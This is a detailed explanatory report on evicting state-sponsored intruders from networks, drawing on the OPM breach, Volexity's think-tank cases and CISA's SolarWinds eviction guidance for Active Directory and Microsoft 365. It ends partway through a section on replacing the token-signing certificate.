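On March 20, 2014, US-CERT, the Department of Homeland Security's computer emergency team, told OPM that data was leaving its network. OPM and US-CERT decided to watch the hacker, whom the committee's staff call X1, to gather counterintelligence. X1 took manuals and other technical material that amounted to a guide to OPM's systems. OPM believed it had the intruder cornered.

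On May 7, while OPM was watching X1, a second hacker, X2, logged in with the OPM credentials of an employee at KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background investigations. X2 then installed malware and created a backdoor, and OPM did not notice.

By late May, X1 was getting close to the background files and had put keystroke-recording software on the workstations of several database administrators. That decided the timing. On May 27 OPM carried out a plan it called the "Big Bang", which, according to The Register (2016), involved shutting down servers and cleaning the infected machines. OPM was confident afterwards that X1 had lost its foothold, but X2 was still inside:

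- In July and August 2014, X2 copied the background investigation files.
- In December, 4.2 million personnel records left the network.
- On March 26, 2015, the intruders began stealing fingerprint data.
- On April 15, 2015, OPM found its first sign of X2, 323 days after the Big Bang.

OPM lost files on more than 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million of them. CBS News reported that a contract employee discovered the breach by tracing stolen data to an outside internet address. Jeff Wagner, OPM's director of IT security operations, later told the committee's staff that the security company Cylance had carried out the quarantine order on OPM's systems that April.

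OPM waited before acting, but spent much of that time following one hacker. Doing so can reveal where that hacker goes but may miss anyone who entered by another route. The committee's staff blamed gaps in OPM's security for the failure to spot X2. Spending tables in their report may help explain those gaps. OPM spent $7 million on cybersecurity in fiscal year 2014, and of the agencies listed, only the Small Business Administration spent less. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) quotes the staff's conclusion that, because OPM kept poor logs, nobody will ever know for certain everything the hackers took.

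Wagner defended the timing of the Big Bang, saying that by late May "the risk of kicking them out too early had come and gone" and the greater danger was leaving the intruder in too long. Jason Chaffetz, the committee's Republican chairman, thought OPM should have acted much sooner. According to Dark Reading's *OPM Breach Two Waves of Attacks Likely Connected Congressional Probe Concludes*, he argued that OPM could have prevented further damage by securing its data in March 2014 and then pulling the plug.

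Chaffetz has a point about the data. Ten weeks of watching let X1 approach the files that mattered most, and OPM could have protected those files without knowing every foothold. An earlier Big Bang might not have stopped X2, though, because X2 arrived with a working contractor login. That login would still have worked after an April cleanup unless OPM had also changed how contractors logged in. The committee's staff concluded that requiring a second login check for remote access, which OPM adopted only in early 2015, would have cut off the intruder's access. That may be too optimistic, since the fingerprint theft began in late March 2015 and a login check does not remove a backdoor already in place.

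The House Oversight Committee's report was also partisan. GCN (2016) reported that the committee's Democrats rejected at least some parts of it, claiming that it had factual deficiencies and put too little blame on contractors. OPM had described the 2014 and 2015 hackers as unrelated, while the committee called the breaches "likely connected and possibly coordinated". X2 was in effect a missed foothold of the same campaign if the majority was right, or a separate intruder that OPM overlooked if OPM was right. In either case, better timing in removing X1's footholds would have left X2 in place.

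### Three break-ins at a think tank

The group behind the SolarWinds intrusions also attacked the think tank in Volexity's account. Volexity, which calls the group Dark Halo, worked on three incidents there in late 2019 and 2020. The group mainly wanted the email of a few executives, policy experts and IT staff.

In the first incident, Volexity found several tools, backdoors and other malware that had let the intruder stay hidden for years. Volexity says the intruder was out of the network before returning for the second incident, but does not describe how it was removed. In the third incident, the intruder entered through the infected Orion software in June and July 2020.

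If an intruder returns using something it kept from last time, such as a stolen key, the eviction was incomplete. The eviction may have been complete if the intruder breaks in by a new route, and better scoping would not have helped. The infected Orion update seems to be a clear example of a new break-in, because it gave the intruder access that did not depend on anything left over from 2019.

The intruder's first return, in the second incident, is harder to classify. Volexity says the intruder got back in by exploiting a flaw in the control panel of Microsoft Exchange, the think tank's email server, which suggests a new break-in. Near the end of that incident, however, Volexity saw the intruder open a mailbox that should have required a second login check from a service called Duo. The email server's records showed a correct username and password but no Duo challenge, and Duo's records showed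 no login attempt.

Volexity worked out what had happened from a copy of the webmail server's memory. The intruder had obtained the secret key that the server used for its connection to Duo, and used it to calculate the value of a browser cookie that the server would accept as proof that the user had passed the second check. The intruder then needed only the user's password to log in.

Volexity does not say when the key was stolen. CISA wrote in its December 2020 alert that the intruder had "previously" stolen it, which could mean during the first incident or earlier in the second, after the intruder had come in through Exchange. If the theft happened during the first incident, the key still worked after the eviction and the think tank's cleanup was incomplete. The two accounts are compatible but suggest different failures, and neither establishes when the theft happened.

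Volexity told victims to change every secret key tied to a service that verifies logins, along with all passwords, including those of service accounts. It also warned against new passwords that resemble the old ones, such as "Summer2020!" after "Spring2020!", since an intruder who knows the old password can guess the new one. CISA later put the secrets used to verify remote-access logins at the top of its list of credentials to replace.

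The third incident also suggests that temporarily evicting a spy may achieve little. In the example Volexity published, the intruder exported a mailbox's messages from March 1, 2020 onward, perhaps because it already had the older ones. An intruder that regains access after a few months can often collect the email it missed, since the messages are still in the mailbox.

### Official advice on timing

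In September 2020, before the SolarWinds campaign became public, the cyber authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued a joint advisory on responding to intrusions, known in the United States as AA20-245A. In its key takeaways, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2020) advised responders to first collect the relevant files, logs and other data for analysis, and then to limit the damage in ways that "avoid tipping off the adversary".

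The think tank's third incident shows why evidence comes first. Volexity suspected the Orion server in July 2020, five months before the campaign became public, but could not establish how the intruder had used it. Someone had rebooted the machines several times before Volexity arrived, which erased much of the evidence in their memory, so Volexity did not feel able to report the matter to SolarWinds.

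The 2025 joint advisory on Chinese state hackers, AA25-239A, comes closer to recommending a single operation. It concerns intruders who often modify routers and keep several ways into the same network. NSA and its partners wrote that, where possible, a full understanding of the intruders' access, followed by simultaneous removal, "may be necessary to achieve a complete and lasting eviction". They also asked defenders to try to identify the full scope of the intrusion before acting, while balancing the goal of full eviction against the damage the intruders could do.

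In its summary of the advisory, NSA advised organizations to understand the hackers' access fully before taking visible action. Because the advice restricts only visible action, defenders can still copy logs, save the contents of memory and watch traffic while they wait.

The 2025 advisory also warns that when one organization responds, the hackers may hide their access on other networks they have compromised and disrupt investigations already under way there. An agency that acts early might therefore protect itself but make it harder for another victim to evict the hackers. If it waits for everyone else, it alone bears the harm caused by the delay.

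### How much surprise was left in 2021

By the time CISA released its eviction guidance in May 2021, the SVR knew that investigators had found the campaign. The discovery had been public for five months, since the day CISA ordered agencies to disconnect Orion, and CISA had been publishing cleanup advice since March. In announcing the guidance, CISA (2021) acknowledged that many organizations had already taken urgent steps to respond and described the new procedure as "an additional level of due diligence".

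CISA had published the eviction plan, so the SVR could read that the worst-hit agencies would disconnect from the internet, which credentials they would change and in what order, and that they had to finish by July 16.

CISA's guidance allowed some visible action before the eviction. The firewall changes in the hardening step could break connections the intruder was using. An intruder who suddenly could not open a remote desktop session between two servers would have reason to suspect a cleanup. CISA evidently thought it worth giving up some secrecy to make the network harder to move through.

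The argument from surprise therefore only weakly supports the 2021 procedure. A much stronger reason is that an intruder who keeps one foothold can use it to restore the rest, whether or not they expected the eviction. This danger also explains why CISA still wanted a map of which systems trusted one another after five months of publicity. An agency that changed its passwords in January without that map could have missed an entire Active Directory forest, and would have had to disrupt everyone's work again when it found out.

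Most of the surprise was gone, though, so each extra week of scoping was worthwhile only for what it found. CISA's July 16 deadline limited the wait, but it still came seven months after the campaign became public. CISA also accepted that scoping would remain incomplete, and warned that discoveries made during the eviction could add new tasks.

### Planning where the intruder cannot read

An agency could still keep its own details secret. The SVR knew the general procedure, but not necessarily which footholds a particular agency had found or what day it planned to disconnect. An intruder that knew the date could steal what it wanted beforehand, and if it knew which footholds had been found, it could work out which were still safe.

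CISA therefore told Category 3 organizations to use "out-of-band" communications, meaning channels that do not depend on any compromised system. The instruction covers all messages and documents about the cleanup, both internal ones and those sent to outsiders such as consultants.

The SVR's hackers had targeted incident responders' email, and at the think tank, the people whose messages they wanted included IT staff. The 2025 joint advisory reports that Chinese state hackers do the same, often compromising mail servers or administrators' devices and accounts to watch for signs of detection.

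CISA did not explain how to set up such a channel, and it is easy to get wrong. If the benefits agency's response team opens a new chat service but lets staff sign in with their usual agency accounts, an intruder who controls the agency's login system could get into the chat too. Separate accounts do not help much if password reset links go to the agency's email, or if people open the chat on a laptop that the intruder can watch. A safer arrangement would use clean devices, accounts with no connection to the agency, and some way for team members to confirm one another's identity, such as meeting in person.

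An intruder could also learn of the plan from routine office records, such as a calendar entry for a weekend shutdown, a purchase order for 300 replacement laptops or a help-desk ticket about changing every password. The team would have to keep its network maps and lists of compromised accounts off the agency's shared drives too.

An operation this large can't be kept completely secret. CISA wanted senior leaders to hold planning sessions throughout the process, and employees need some warning before an agency goes offline for several days. The agency can announce an outage through its normal channels and share the reason, findings and exact steps only on a separate channel. It will need that channel during the eviction anyway, since disconnecting the network may also cut off staff email and chat.

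## Evicting the intruder from the internal network

Nine of the eleven eviction steps deal with the agency's internal network. Some remove footholds that analysts found while scoping, such as malware or an altered computer. Others replace keys and passwords across the organization, so that stolen copies stop working even if nobody has noticed the theft. CISA gave few reasons for the order of the steps. Staff clean and rebuild machines before they change most passwords, presumably so that malware cannot capture the new ones. The krbtgt resets come earlier, probably because they take a long time.

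Jermaine Roebuck, CISA's associate director for threat hunting, said in 2025 that organizations had struggled for years to work out which eviction steps to take and in what order, according to MeriTalk. That July, CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) introduced software that builds an eviction plan by matching individual countermeasures from a database to what the intruder did.

### Cutting the connection

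Step 1, disconnecting the network from the internet, leaves the intruder's footholds in place but stops the intruder from using most of them. Malware such as SUNBURST gets its commands by connecting out from inside the network, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not stop it. With traffic cut in both directions, the malware may keep running, but it cannot reach the intruder's servers.

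The krbtgt resets alone can take more than ten hours, and most passwords do not change until step 8. The intruder cannot connect and respond during this time because the agency is disconnected. If the eviction succeeds, the intruder loses access when the agency disconnects and does not regain it when the agency reconnects.

CISA warned that an agency must understand its internal and external connections before it cuts them. Staff may overlook a branch office's own broadband line or a contractor's private link into the network, or they may cut a connection that a critical service depends on. They also need to collect patches and clean copies of Windows and router software before disconnecting, or bring them in later over a separate, clean connection.

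An agency does not have to disconnect everything if it can "authoritatively and comprehensively" identify the compromised systems, endpoints and identities that connect to the internet, and take them offline without affecting the rest. This still breaks the intruder's control while keeping more of the network running.

An agency might qualify if the intruder had reached only a small test network with its own accounts, and complete records showed no logins from there to anywhere else. Most Category 3 agencies would probably struggle to qualify, because the list has to cover identities as well as machines, and an intruder with the krbtgt key can impersonate anyone in the domain. CISA warned immediately after stating the exception that stolen credentials often look like normal use. An agency cannot produce a complete list if it cannot tell the intruder's logins from its employees'. If gaps in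 its logs force it to assume its administrator credentials are stolen, those gaps also rule out the exception.

### Why the krbtgt key needs two resets

A genuine login ticket lasts ten hours by default, but one forged with Mimikatz, the credential-theft tool that CrowdStrike saw this intruder use, lasts ten years unless the intruder sets a different lifetime. The ten-year figure comes from *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA, the NSA and three other agencies. Careful intruders make forged tickets resemble genuine ones, so the guide recommends two resets whenever an organization suspects a compromise, even if nobody has found a forged ticket.

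One reset is not enough because domain controllers accept both the current krbtgt key and the previous one. Without this overlap, every change would invalidate the tickets people were already using. Suppose the benefits agency starts its eviction on a Friday evening, and the intruder has a ticket forged with the existing key, key 0:

| Time | What staff do | Keys accepted afterwards | Ticket forged with key 0 |
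|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6:00 p.m. | Disconnect from the internet | Key 0 and the key before it | Works inside the network |
| Friday, 7:00 p.m. | Reset krbtgt, creating key 1 | Keys 1 and 0 | Still works |
| Friday, 8:30 p.m. | Confirm that every domain controller has key 1 | Keys 1 and 0 | Still works |
| Saturday, 7:00 a.m. | Reset krbtgt again, creating key 2 | Keys 2 and 1 | Fails wherever key 2 has arrived |
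| Saturday, 8:30 a.m. | Confirm that every domain controller has key 2 | Keys 2 and 1 | Fails everywhere |

Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery*, the procedure CISA refers to, requires a ten-hour wait between resets, to match the default lifetime of a ticket. An organization that allows longer ticket lifetimes has to wait longer. In the example, a domain controller that had not yet received key 1 could have issued a genuine ticket under key 0 as late as 8:30 p.m. on Friday. That ticket would expire at 6:30 a.m. on Saturday, half an hour before the second reset, so the reset would not disrupt its owner.

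The wait between resets mainly avoids disrupting normal work. Shaikh and Garg, two Microsoft engineers who answered customers' questions about the reset, wrote that a gap of ten hours or more may greatly reduce disruption but may add nothing to security. The forged ticket keeps working during the gap. An agency in a hurry could do the second reset as soon as every domain controller had key 1, but people and programs would have to log in again. In 2021 CISA required only that the first reset finish before the second began, and warned that this could take a long time on a large network. CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice* (2025), an entry in its newer database, advises waiting at least ten hours.

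The resets can cause trouble even with the wait. Shaikh and Garg warned that applications may all request new tickets at once and overload the domain controllers. Some non-Windows machines have been unable to get a new ticket until their old one expired. A domain controller that was out of contact during the resets may be unable to work with the others afterward. Staff also cannot repair a single failed controller from an older backup, which contains the wrong key. CISA added that a domain whose krbtgt password has never changed may have problems copying the new key between controllers, since the old key may rely on outdated encryption.

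The two resets cancel key 0, but domain controllers still accept key 1. If malware on a domain controller copied key 1 on Friday night, the intruder could use it to forge working tickets from the time the network reconnected until staff did a third reset. It is therefore best to remove known malware from domain controllers before the first reset, or at least before the second.

Staff can also miss a key because an organization can have several krbtgt accounts. Each domain has its own, so staff must repeat the procedure in every affected domain. Read-only domain controllers, which hold a copy of the directory that they cannot change, have separate krbtgt accounts that the Microsoft procedure does not cover. Some organizations also have a krbtgt_AzureAD account for logins that involve Microsoft's cloud, and Shaikh and Garg describe a different command for replacing its key.

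### Malware, network devices and second login checks

In step 3, staff remove the malware and backdoors that analysts found before the eviction. CISA suggested doing this while waiting for the krbtgt resets. Any backdoor the analysts missed stays in place and can make outbound connections again after the network reconnects.

Step 4 covers routers, switches and other network devices. CISA told staff to wait until the krbtgt resets were complete, presumably because restarting a router during the resets could stop the new key from reaching a domain controller. For each device that Orion managed, staff check the firmware (built-in software) against the manufacturer's digital fingerprint. If possible, they also load a clean copy and restart the device. This is safer than only checking the firmware, because an intruder who controls a router may also control what it reports about itself.

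The clean copy of the firmware should come from the manufacturer. Orion servers could store firmware for the devices they managed, and in its December 2020 alert CISA told organizations to verify those stored copies too. New firmware does not necessarily correct altered settings, so agencies audit the settings before the eviction. The firmware check covers only devices that Orion managed, but an intruder with a network administrator's password might have reached others.

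In step 5, staff review every device registered for second login checks, especially those used for remote access, and remove any that look suspicious or that they cannot account for. An intruder who has taken over an account may be able to register their own phone or code generator and use it to pass the account's second check. Reviewing the devices may mean asking each owner, which is slow in a large agency whose email is down. This step would not have stopped the intruder at the think tank, who had the secret key behind the Duo check and needed no registered device. Step 8 includes changing such keys.

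### Which machines to wipe

In step 6, staff decide which computers to reimage, meaning erase and set up again from a clean copy. CISA proposed reimaging any computer that a known malicious action had altered. It said the agency may be able to leave a computer alone if the intruder read data on it but there is no sign that anything changed.

Suppose the intruder used the benefits agency's backup account on two servers. On one, analysts find a program that loads Cobalt Strike, so staff wipe the server. On the other, the intruder copied some documents and apparently did nothing else. CISA still counts the second server as compromised, but staff may not have to wipe it.

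Wiping a disk is more thorough than the malware removal in step 3 because it also destroys any malware there that analysts missed. The test is less reliable for the machines an agency keeps. This intruder restored scheduled tasks after using them and switched off detailed logging during intensive work, so an altered machine could look unaltered. An agency with poor records would be wise to wipe more machines than the test requires.

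In December 2020, CISA advised rebuilding everything Orion monitored. The test exempts many of those machines, which may be unavoidable on a large network. Microsoft's *Planning for Compromise* says that once intruders have compromised Active Directory, the standard advice to "flatten and rebuild" every compromised system is not feasible.

### Taking back administrator control

In step 7, an agency changes how its administrators work so that an intruder with one stolen password can get into fewer machines. CISA told agencies to use Microsoft's Local Administrator Password Solution, which gives the local administrator account on each Windows computer a different password. Organizations often set up computers by copying one master installation, which can leave hundreds of them with the same local administrator password. Agencies that set up computers this way have to change the password on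 each copy afterwards.

Administrators also move to privileged access workstations, computers they use only for administrative work, beginning with the people who run Active Directory. If someone reads email and manages the domain on the same laptop, one malicious attachment can compromise the whole domain. Each set of administrative tasks gets its own account, with a second login check and only the rights those tasks require. Staff remove unnecessary accounts, some of which the intruder may have created. CISA advised starting with changes that need no new skills and are unlikely to disrupt operations.

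CISA's eviction list does not introduce dedicated workstations until step 7, five steps after the krbtgt resets. Without them, the team might log in with its most powerful accounts on a computer the intruder controls. Shyne and Prager's *Domain of Thrones*, a guide to recovering a compromised domain, repeats Microsoft's advice to do the work from a trusted device built from a clean source, and recommends new accounts made for the purpose. CISA did mention the workstations in its advice on hardening the network before the eviction, and an agency should have at least a few ready before it disconnects.

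### Changing every secret

Step 8 is titled "Rotate all the Secrets". To rotate a secret is to replace it and stop accepting the old one. This is the broadest of the resets, and CISA's list covers these groups:

| Secret | What an intruder could do with the old one |
|---|---|
| Keys that generate second-check codes for remote access | Pass the second check without the user's device |
| Passwords of Active Directory administrators, services and employees | Log in as that person or program |
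| The repair-mode password on each domain controller | Get into the controller with an account that staff rarely use |
| Stored password hashes of employees who log in with smart cards | Log in as the employee without the card |
| Local administrator passwords | Control one computer, or many that share a password |
| Passwords on systems outside Active Directory | Reach important applications that a domain-wide reset misses |
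| Passwords and keys for network devices | Change a router's settings or redirect its traffic |

Smart-card users are easy to overlook because they may not know their passwords. Active Directory still stores a hash for each of them, and NTLM, an older Windows login method, accepts the hash itself as proof of identity. Issuing a new card would not keep out an intruder who had the old hash if that hash still worked.

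An intruder can also obtain the new passwords when staff change them. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that someone with continuing access to a domain controller may copy its database regularly and collect the new hashes after each change. An intruder can also turn on reversible encryption for selected accounts, so that at the next password change Active Directory stores a copy of the new password that the intruder can recover in readable form. Staff should look for that setting before step 8. The risk of exposing new passwords is another reason to clean the domain controllers first.

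Shyne and Prager suggest requiring each employee to choose a new password at the next login, then locking the accounts of those who have not done so after several days. If the network reconnects before an employee logs in, an intruder who knows the old password can use it to choose the new one. The agency could prevent this by finishing all the changes while disconnected or by assigning random passwords itself. The prompt to choose a new password also fails for accounts set so that the password never expires or the user cannot change it, so staff have to find and reset those accounts separately.

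Service accounts cause the most trouble because old programs may stop working when their passwords change. Shyne and Prager recommend that security engineers and system administrators decide together which suspected accounts they can change at once and which need testing. Postponing any account is a risk, though, and the SolarWinds intruder had taken service-account tickets to crack the passwords offline. New passwords for these accounts should be long and random, since the intruder could try the same method again.

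CISA also told staff to watch for failed logins after they change the credentials for network devices. A failed login may mean that someone forgot to update the credentials in a monitoring program, or that the intruder is trying an old password.

### Machine passwords and restarts

After separating and cleaning the cloud accounts in step 9, staff return to the internal network for step 10. Every Windows computer in a domain has its own account and password, which it uses to identify itself to domain controllers. An intruder who steals the hash of that password can forge tickets, called Silver Tickets, for services on that computer and use them without contacting a domain controller. The krbtgt resets do not affect these tickets.

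*Machine Account Password Process* (Singh, 2009) explains that each computer, not the domain controller, starts its own password change, by default every 30 days, and that an overdue password continues to work. CISA told agencies to shorten the interval to two or three days during the eviction. If the last changes were spread evenly over the previous 30 days, about 90 percent of computers would have passwords more than three days old. Those computers would be due for a change as soon as they received the new setting, and the rest would follow within three days.

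However, one change may not cancel a stolen password. Microsoft's *Use Netdom.exe to reset machine account passwords* explains that Windows keeps the current and previous machine passwords and sometimes falls back on the older one. To be safe, a computer should change its password twice, as with krbtgt. With a three-day interval, most computers would make the second change three days after the first, but a computer that had changed its password just before the new setting arrived would need six days in all. CISA listed the shorter interval near the end of the phase, but an agency that hopes to reconnect within five days would do better to set it on the first day.

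Shyne and Prager provide a script that speeds this up by making each computer change its password immediately, though the computer may lose its connection to the domain until staff repair it. An intruder could interfere with the normal process by using a Windows setting that turns off password changes. Staff can find computers that have not changed their passwords by checking the date of each one's last change in Active Directory.

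Step 10 also includes clearing every machine's DNS cache, a temporary record of the IP addresses for domain names. CISA did not give a reason, but old entries could send a computer to an address the agency no longer trusts.

Staff then restart every server and workstation, which removes any malware that exists only in memory. One example is Skeleton Key, which makes a domain controller accept a master password for any account while users' normal passwords still work. The Australian Signals Directorate says restarting the controller removes it, but an intruder who still has administrator rights there can install it again.

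Restarting a computer also clears its stored tickets. If the intruder used a forged login ticket to get a ticket for a file server shortly before the second krbtgt reset, the file server ticket would keep working for up to ten hours by default, because it depends on the file server's password. Restarting the computer that holds the ticket removes it. But malware on the disk may run again after a restart, as did the Linux backdoor that CrowdStrike found.

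### Computers that miss the eviction

A laptop that is switched off or away during the eviction misses the restart and every update. CISA suggested quarantining such machines. Before releasing one, staff could check its patches, antivirus definitions and monitoring software, and run specific scans.

Singh describes a laptop used at home for four months without a connection to the office network. It keeps its old machine password because it cannot reach a domain controller to change it. The old password still works when the laptop returns to the office network, and the laptop then tries again to change it, as Microsoft later confirmed for employees working remotely.

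A quarantined laptop must still reach a domain controller, to change its password, and the servers that supply its updates, so the quarantine network cannot be sealed completely. Malware on the laptop could also use those connections, so wiping the laptop is safer if there is any sign of compromise. Quarantine also doesn't stop an intruder who copied the laptop's machine password in 2020 from using it on another computer while the laptop is away. The agency can prevent this by disabling the laptop's Active Directory account until the laptop returns.

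### What can survive the eviction

Even an agency that follows all these steps may miss some footholds. An undiscovered backdoor can survive on a machine that looks unaltered. Active Directory also contains keys and permissions that neither the search for malware nor CISA's list of secrets covers:

- **Certificate authority keys.** Many organizations run a server that issues digital certificates, which people and computers can use to log in. An intruder who copies its private key can forge a certificate for any user, and a new password will not cancel it. After such a theft, Shyne and Prager recommend replacing the main certificate server and reissuing the certificates that depend on it.
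- **Trust keys.** Domains that trust each other share a password. Shyne and Prager explain that an intruder who has lost the krbtgt key can use a stolen trust key to forge tickets and regain access through another domain. Windows changes the key every 30 days but keeps the previous one, so staff need to replace it twice.
- **The key behind managed service accounts.** Domain controllers use one root key to generate passwords for group managed service accounts, so someone who stole that key might be able to work out the passwords. In its December 2020 alert, CISA recommended these accounts as a defense against password cracking, and agencies that followed the advice have more of them to protect.
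- **Hidden permissions.** Active Directory can record an account's former identities, so that people keep their access when they move between domains. An intruder can add an administrator's identity to an ordinary account, which then has administrator rights without appearing in the list of administrators. A password reset may lock the intruder out of the account, but the rights remain.

Staff who know to look for these can deal with all of them without abandoning the domain. The exception is the backup key for Windows' data protection system, which can decrypt the passwords and other secrets that employees have saved on their computers. Active Directory has no way to change this key, so an intruder who steals it can use it indefinitely. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, the only remedy Microsoft supports is to build a new domain and move every user into it.

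## Evicting the intruder from Microsoft 365 and Azure

An intruder can still reach Microsoft 365 and Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, after an agency disconnects its network from the internet. Both services stay online, and the intruder can get in without malware, using only a forged token or a certificate attached to an application.

The disconnection may lock out employees without locking out the intruder. An employee at home can't log in again while the agency's identity server is offline, but the intruder doesn't need that server because it signs its own tokens.

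CISA left the cloud until step 9 of the eviction, after the internal password changes. In *Remediation and Hardening Strategies for Microsoft 365 to Defend Against UNC2452* (2021), Burns, McWhirt and colleagues at Mandiant, then part of FireEye, recommended the same order. They reasoned that the internal network holds the secrets that intruders use to get into the cloud. If an agency cleaned its cloud accounts first, an intruder could steal another key from the internal network and get back into them.

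### How the intruder forges a login

Many organizations run federation on a Microsoft server called AD FS. To forge logins from one, the intruder collected three things, according to Burns and colleagues:

1. **The token-signing certificate and its private key.** AD FS keeps these encrypted in a database. The intruder copied the database file, or extracted the data with PowerShell (a Windows command tool) or a program of its own.
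2. **The value that decrypts them.** Active Directory stores this value, and by default only domain administrators and the AD FS service account can read it.
3. **Each user's ImmutableID.** This identifier ties an employee's internal account to its copy in the cloud. Any logged-in user can look it up.

The intruder has to collect these only once. When the intruder presents a forged token, Microsoft 365 checks the signature, issuer, expiry time and ImmutableID, and finds them all correct. It also applies any access rules the organization has set. Burns and colleagues therefore recommended accepting administrators' logins only from the organization's own internet addresses, which a forged token can't fake. They exempted emergency accounts in case the rule locked everyone out, so staff would have to watch those accounts closely.

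CISA had advised matching cloud logins against the identity server's records, but Burns and colleagues thought this impractical for most organizations. A login could take 24 hours to appear in the cloud records, one login could produce several entries on each side, and the two systems' clocks might not match. They had also seen this intruder give its tokens unusually long lifetimes, which CISA listed as a sign to look for, but Microsoft's login records did not show customers a token's lifetime. They suggested looking for unfamiliar devices and locations instead. Since none of these searches is reliable, an agency should replace the signing certificate whenever the intruder could have reached it, without waiting to find a forged login.

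### Finding out what the intruder changed

Agencies start work on the cloud in pre-eviction step 6. Many used Azure AD Connect, which copies accounts from Active Directory to the cloud and matches each pair through a value called the source anchor. CISA told agencies to identify this value because they would need it to cut the connection and restore it later. If staff reconnected with a different anchor, the cloud directory might not match employees to their existing accounts.

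Staff then run Sparrow or a similar tool to look for altered applications and federation settings. CISA (2020) released Sparrow, a free tool for incident responders, on December 24, 2020. It searches the cloud audit log for signs of this kind of intrusion and lists the organization's domains and the permissions of its service principals. It has read-only access and saves its results as spreadsheets.

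CISA (2021) described two complementary tools in a January alert. Hawk gathers login data for one user or the whole organization, and CrowdStrike's Reporting Tool for Azure helps staff review permissions and settings. Mandiant had a similar script, Azure AD Investigator, but Burns and colleagues warned that it could flag legitimate activity because administrators use many of the same techniques as intruders.

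These tools could not recover deleted audit logs. CISA noted in the alert that standard government licenses kept the logs for 90 days, and that upgrading to a one-year license did not restore entries already deleted. An agency that first ran Sparrow on May 14, 2021, with a standard license and no saved copies of its logs, would have seen no entries from before February 13. But if the intruder had attached a certificate to an application in 2020 and left it there, staff could still find it in the application's current settings.

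CISA had also seen the intruder create a temporary application and use it to give an existing one more permissions. Once the logs expired, staff might find the extra permissions with no record of where they came from. Staff therefore have to check whether each application still needs its access, as well as look for suspicious activity.

The last task in step 6 is to review every privileged account and application, including the accounts of outside cloud providers. A reseller's employee may have an account in the reseller's system that can also administer the agency's system, and changing every password at the agency does not affect that account. In an October 2021 update, Burns and colleagues reported that hackers were using such relationships to gain administrator rights over the systems of providers' customers.

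### Separating the cloud administrators

Eviction step 9 has ten parts, labeled a to j. In part a, staff review the systems that verify users' identities, turn on detailed logging and record which privileged accounts should exist. In part b, they secure Azure AD Connect. Burns and colleagues recommended replacing the credentials of the accounts this program uses. One of those accounts is in the cloud, so resetting Active Directory passwords doesn't affect it. In part c, staff decide what to do about federation.

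Part d calls for new administrator accounts that exist only in the cloud, require multifactor authentication, and have only the rights administrators need. Without this separation, an intruder who controls the internal network can also gain control of the cloud. Hackers had searched victims' directories for internal accounts with powerful cloud roles, then tried to steal their passwords.

Microsoft explained that an intruder could still get in through account synchronization after federation was cut. An intruder who controls Active Directory can change an internal account or group, and the synchronization program may carry the change to the cloud. Microsoft therefore advised giving synchronized accounts no more than an ordinary user's rights, whether directly or through a group inside another group. In part f, CISA had staff double-check that no internal account still had administrator rights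 in Microsoft 365.

Burns and colleagues warned that an intruder can forge a login even for an account that looks cloud-only if it has an ImmutableID, because Microsoft 365 accepts tokens from one federated domain for users in any of the organization's domains. They advised deleting such accounts and creating new ones.

Staff revoke all existing Microsoft 365 tokens in part e, between these two parts. After a login, programs such as Outlook keep a refresh token, which lets them stay connected without asking for the password again. Revoking these tokens makes everyone log in again, including an intruder using a stolen session. If staff did this before fixing the privileged accounts, an intruder with an administrator's password could log in and get new tokens.

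Burns and colleagues put this step last, after removing the intruder's certificates from applications, whereas CISA did not have staff clean the applications until part i. Under CISA's sequence, an intruder who controls an application that can change administrator roles could create a new administrator after part e. An agency following that sequence would be wise to check its administrators and revoke all tokens again after part i.

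### Mailboxes, settings and applications

In part g, staff review compromised mailboxes and undo any unwelcome changes. Microsoft's December 2020 advice on recovering from a systemic identity compromise listed what responders should check: forwarding and other inbox rules, folder permissions, registered phones, and who else could open the mailbox. In March 2021 Burns and colleagues reported that hackers had changed folder permissions to make some victims' inboxes readable by every other user in the organization. The hackers could then read those inboxes with any employee's password, and replacing the mailbox owner's password would not stop them.

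Part h covers organization-wide settings, and part i covers applications. In part j, CISA told agencies to "perform IdP review and eviction" but gave no details. An IdP, or identity provider, is a service that verifies users' identities. Presumably staff return to each one, including outside providers such as Okta, and remove anything the intruder added.

### A certificate on the backup program

Suppose the unexplained certificate at the benefits agency belongs to its backup program, which has permission to read every mailbox. In August 2020 the intruder forged a login for an employee who managed cloud applications, and used that employee's rights to add the certificate. Since then, the intruder has presented the certificate to Microsoft from a computer outside the agency, received a token as the backup program, and downloaded email. No person logs in, so Microsoft never asks for a second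 authentication factor.

Most of the eviction does nothing to stop this:

| Eviction step | Effect on the intruder's access to email |
|---|---|
| Disconnecting the agency's network | None, because the connection runs directly to Microsoft |
| Resetting krbtgt and employees' passwords | None, because the program logs in with a certificate |
| Reimaging computers | None, because the certificate is in the cloud directory |
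| Replacing the token-signing certificate | Stops logins forged with the old key, but the program's certificate still works |
| Creating cloud-only administrators | Makes it harder to add another certificate, but leaves this one |
| Revoking users' tokens | None, because the intruder can use the certificate to get another token |
| Reviewing applications (part i) | Ends the access once staff find and remove the certificate |

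Sparrow may already have listed the certificate during scoping. To decide whether it is legitimate, staff can look up when it became valid and ask the people who run the backup program. They have to search both the application's original registration and its service principal, since each can have credentials. Burns and colleagues found that the intruder had used both.

Staff might have trouble using the logs to separate the intruder's logins from those of the real backup program. If the intruder added a credential through Azure's website, the log showed one of Microsoft's addresses instead of the intruder's. Later login records showed the address the application connected from, but not which credential it used.

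CISA's guidance was weaker on applications than on passwords. It had agencies replace every employee's password, even passwords it had no reason to suspect, but told them to fix only the applications that the intruder had compromised. The long list of secrets in step 8 does not mention application credentials. If staff mistake the intruder's certificate for a legitimate one, it stays in place.

A safer method would be to replace every credential on any application that can read all mail or change administrator roles. Each application would stop working until someone installed its new credential. Microsoft described the same tradeoff for recovery in general, saying that an organization can regain control with high confidence even if its investigation is incomplete, but that doing so is so disruptive that most organizations fix only what the investigation finds.

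### Replacing the token-signing certificate

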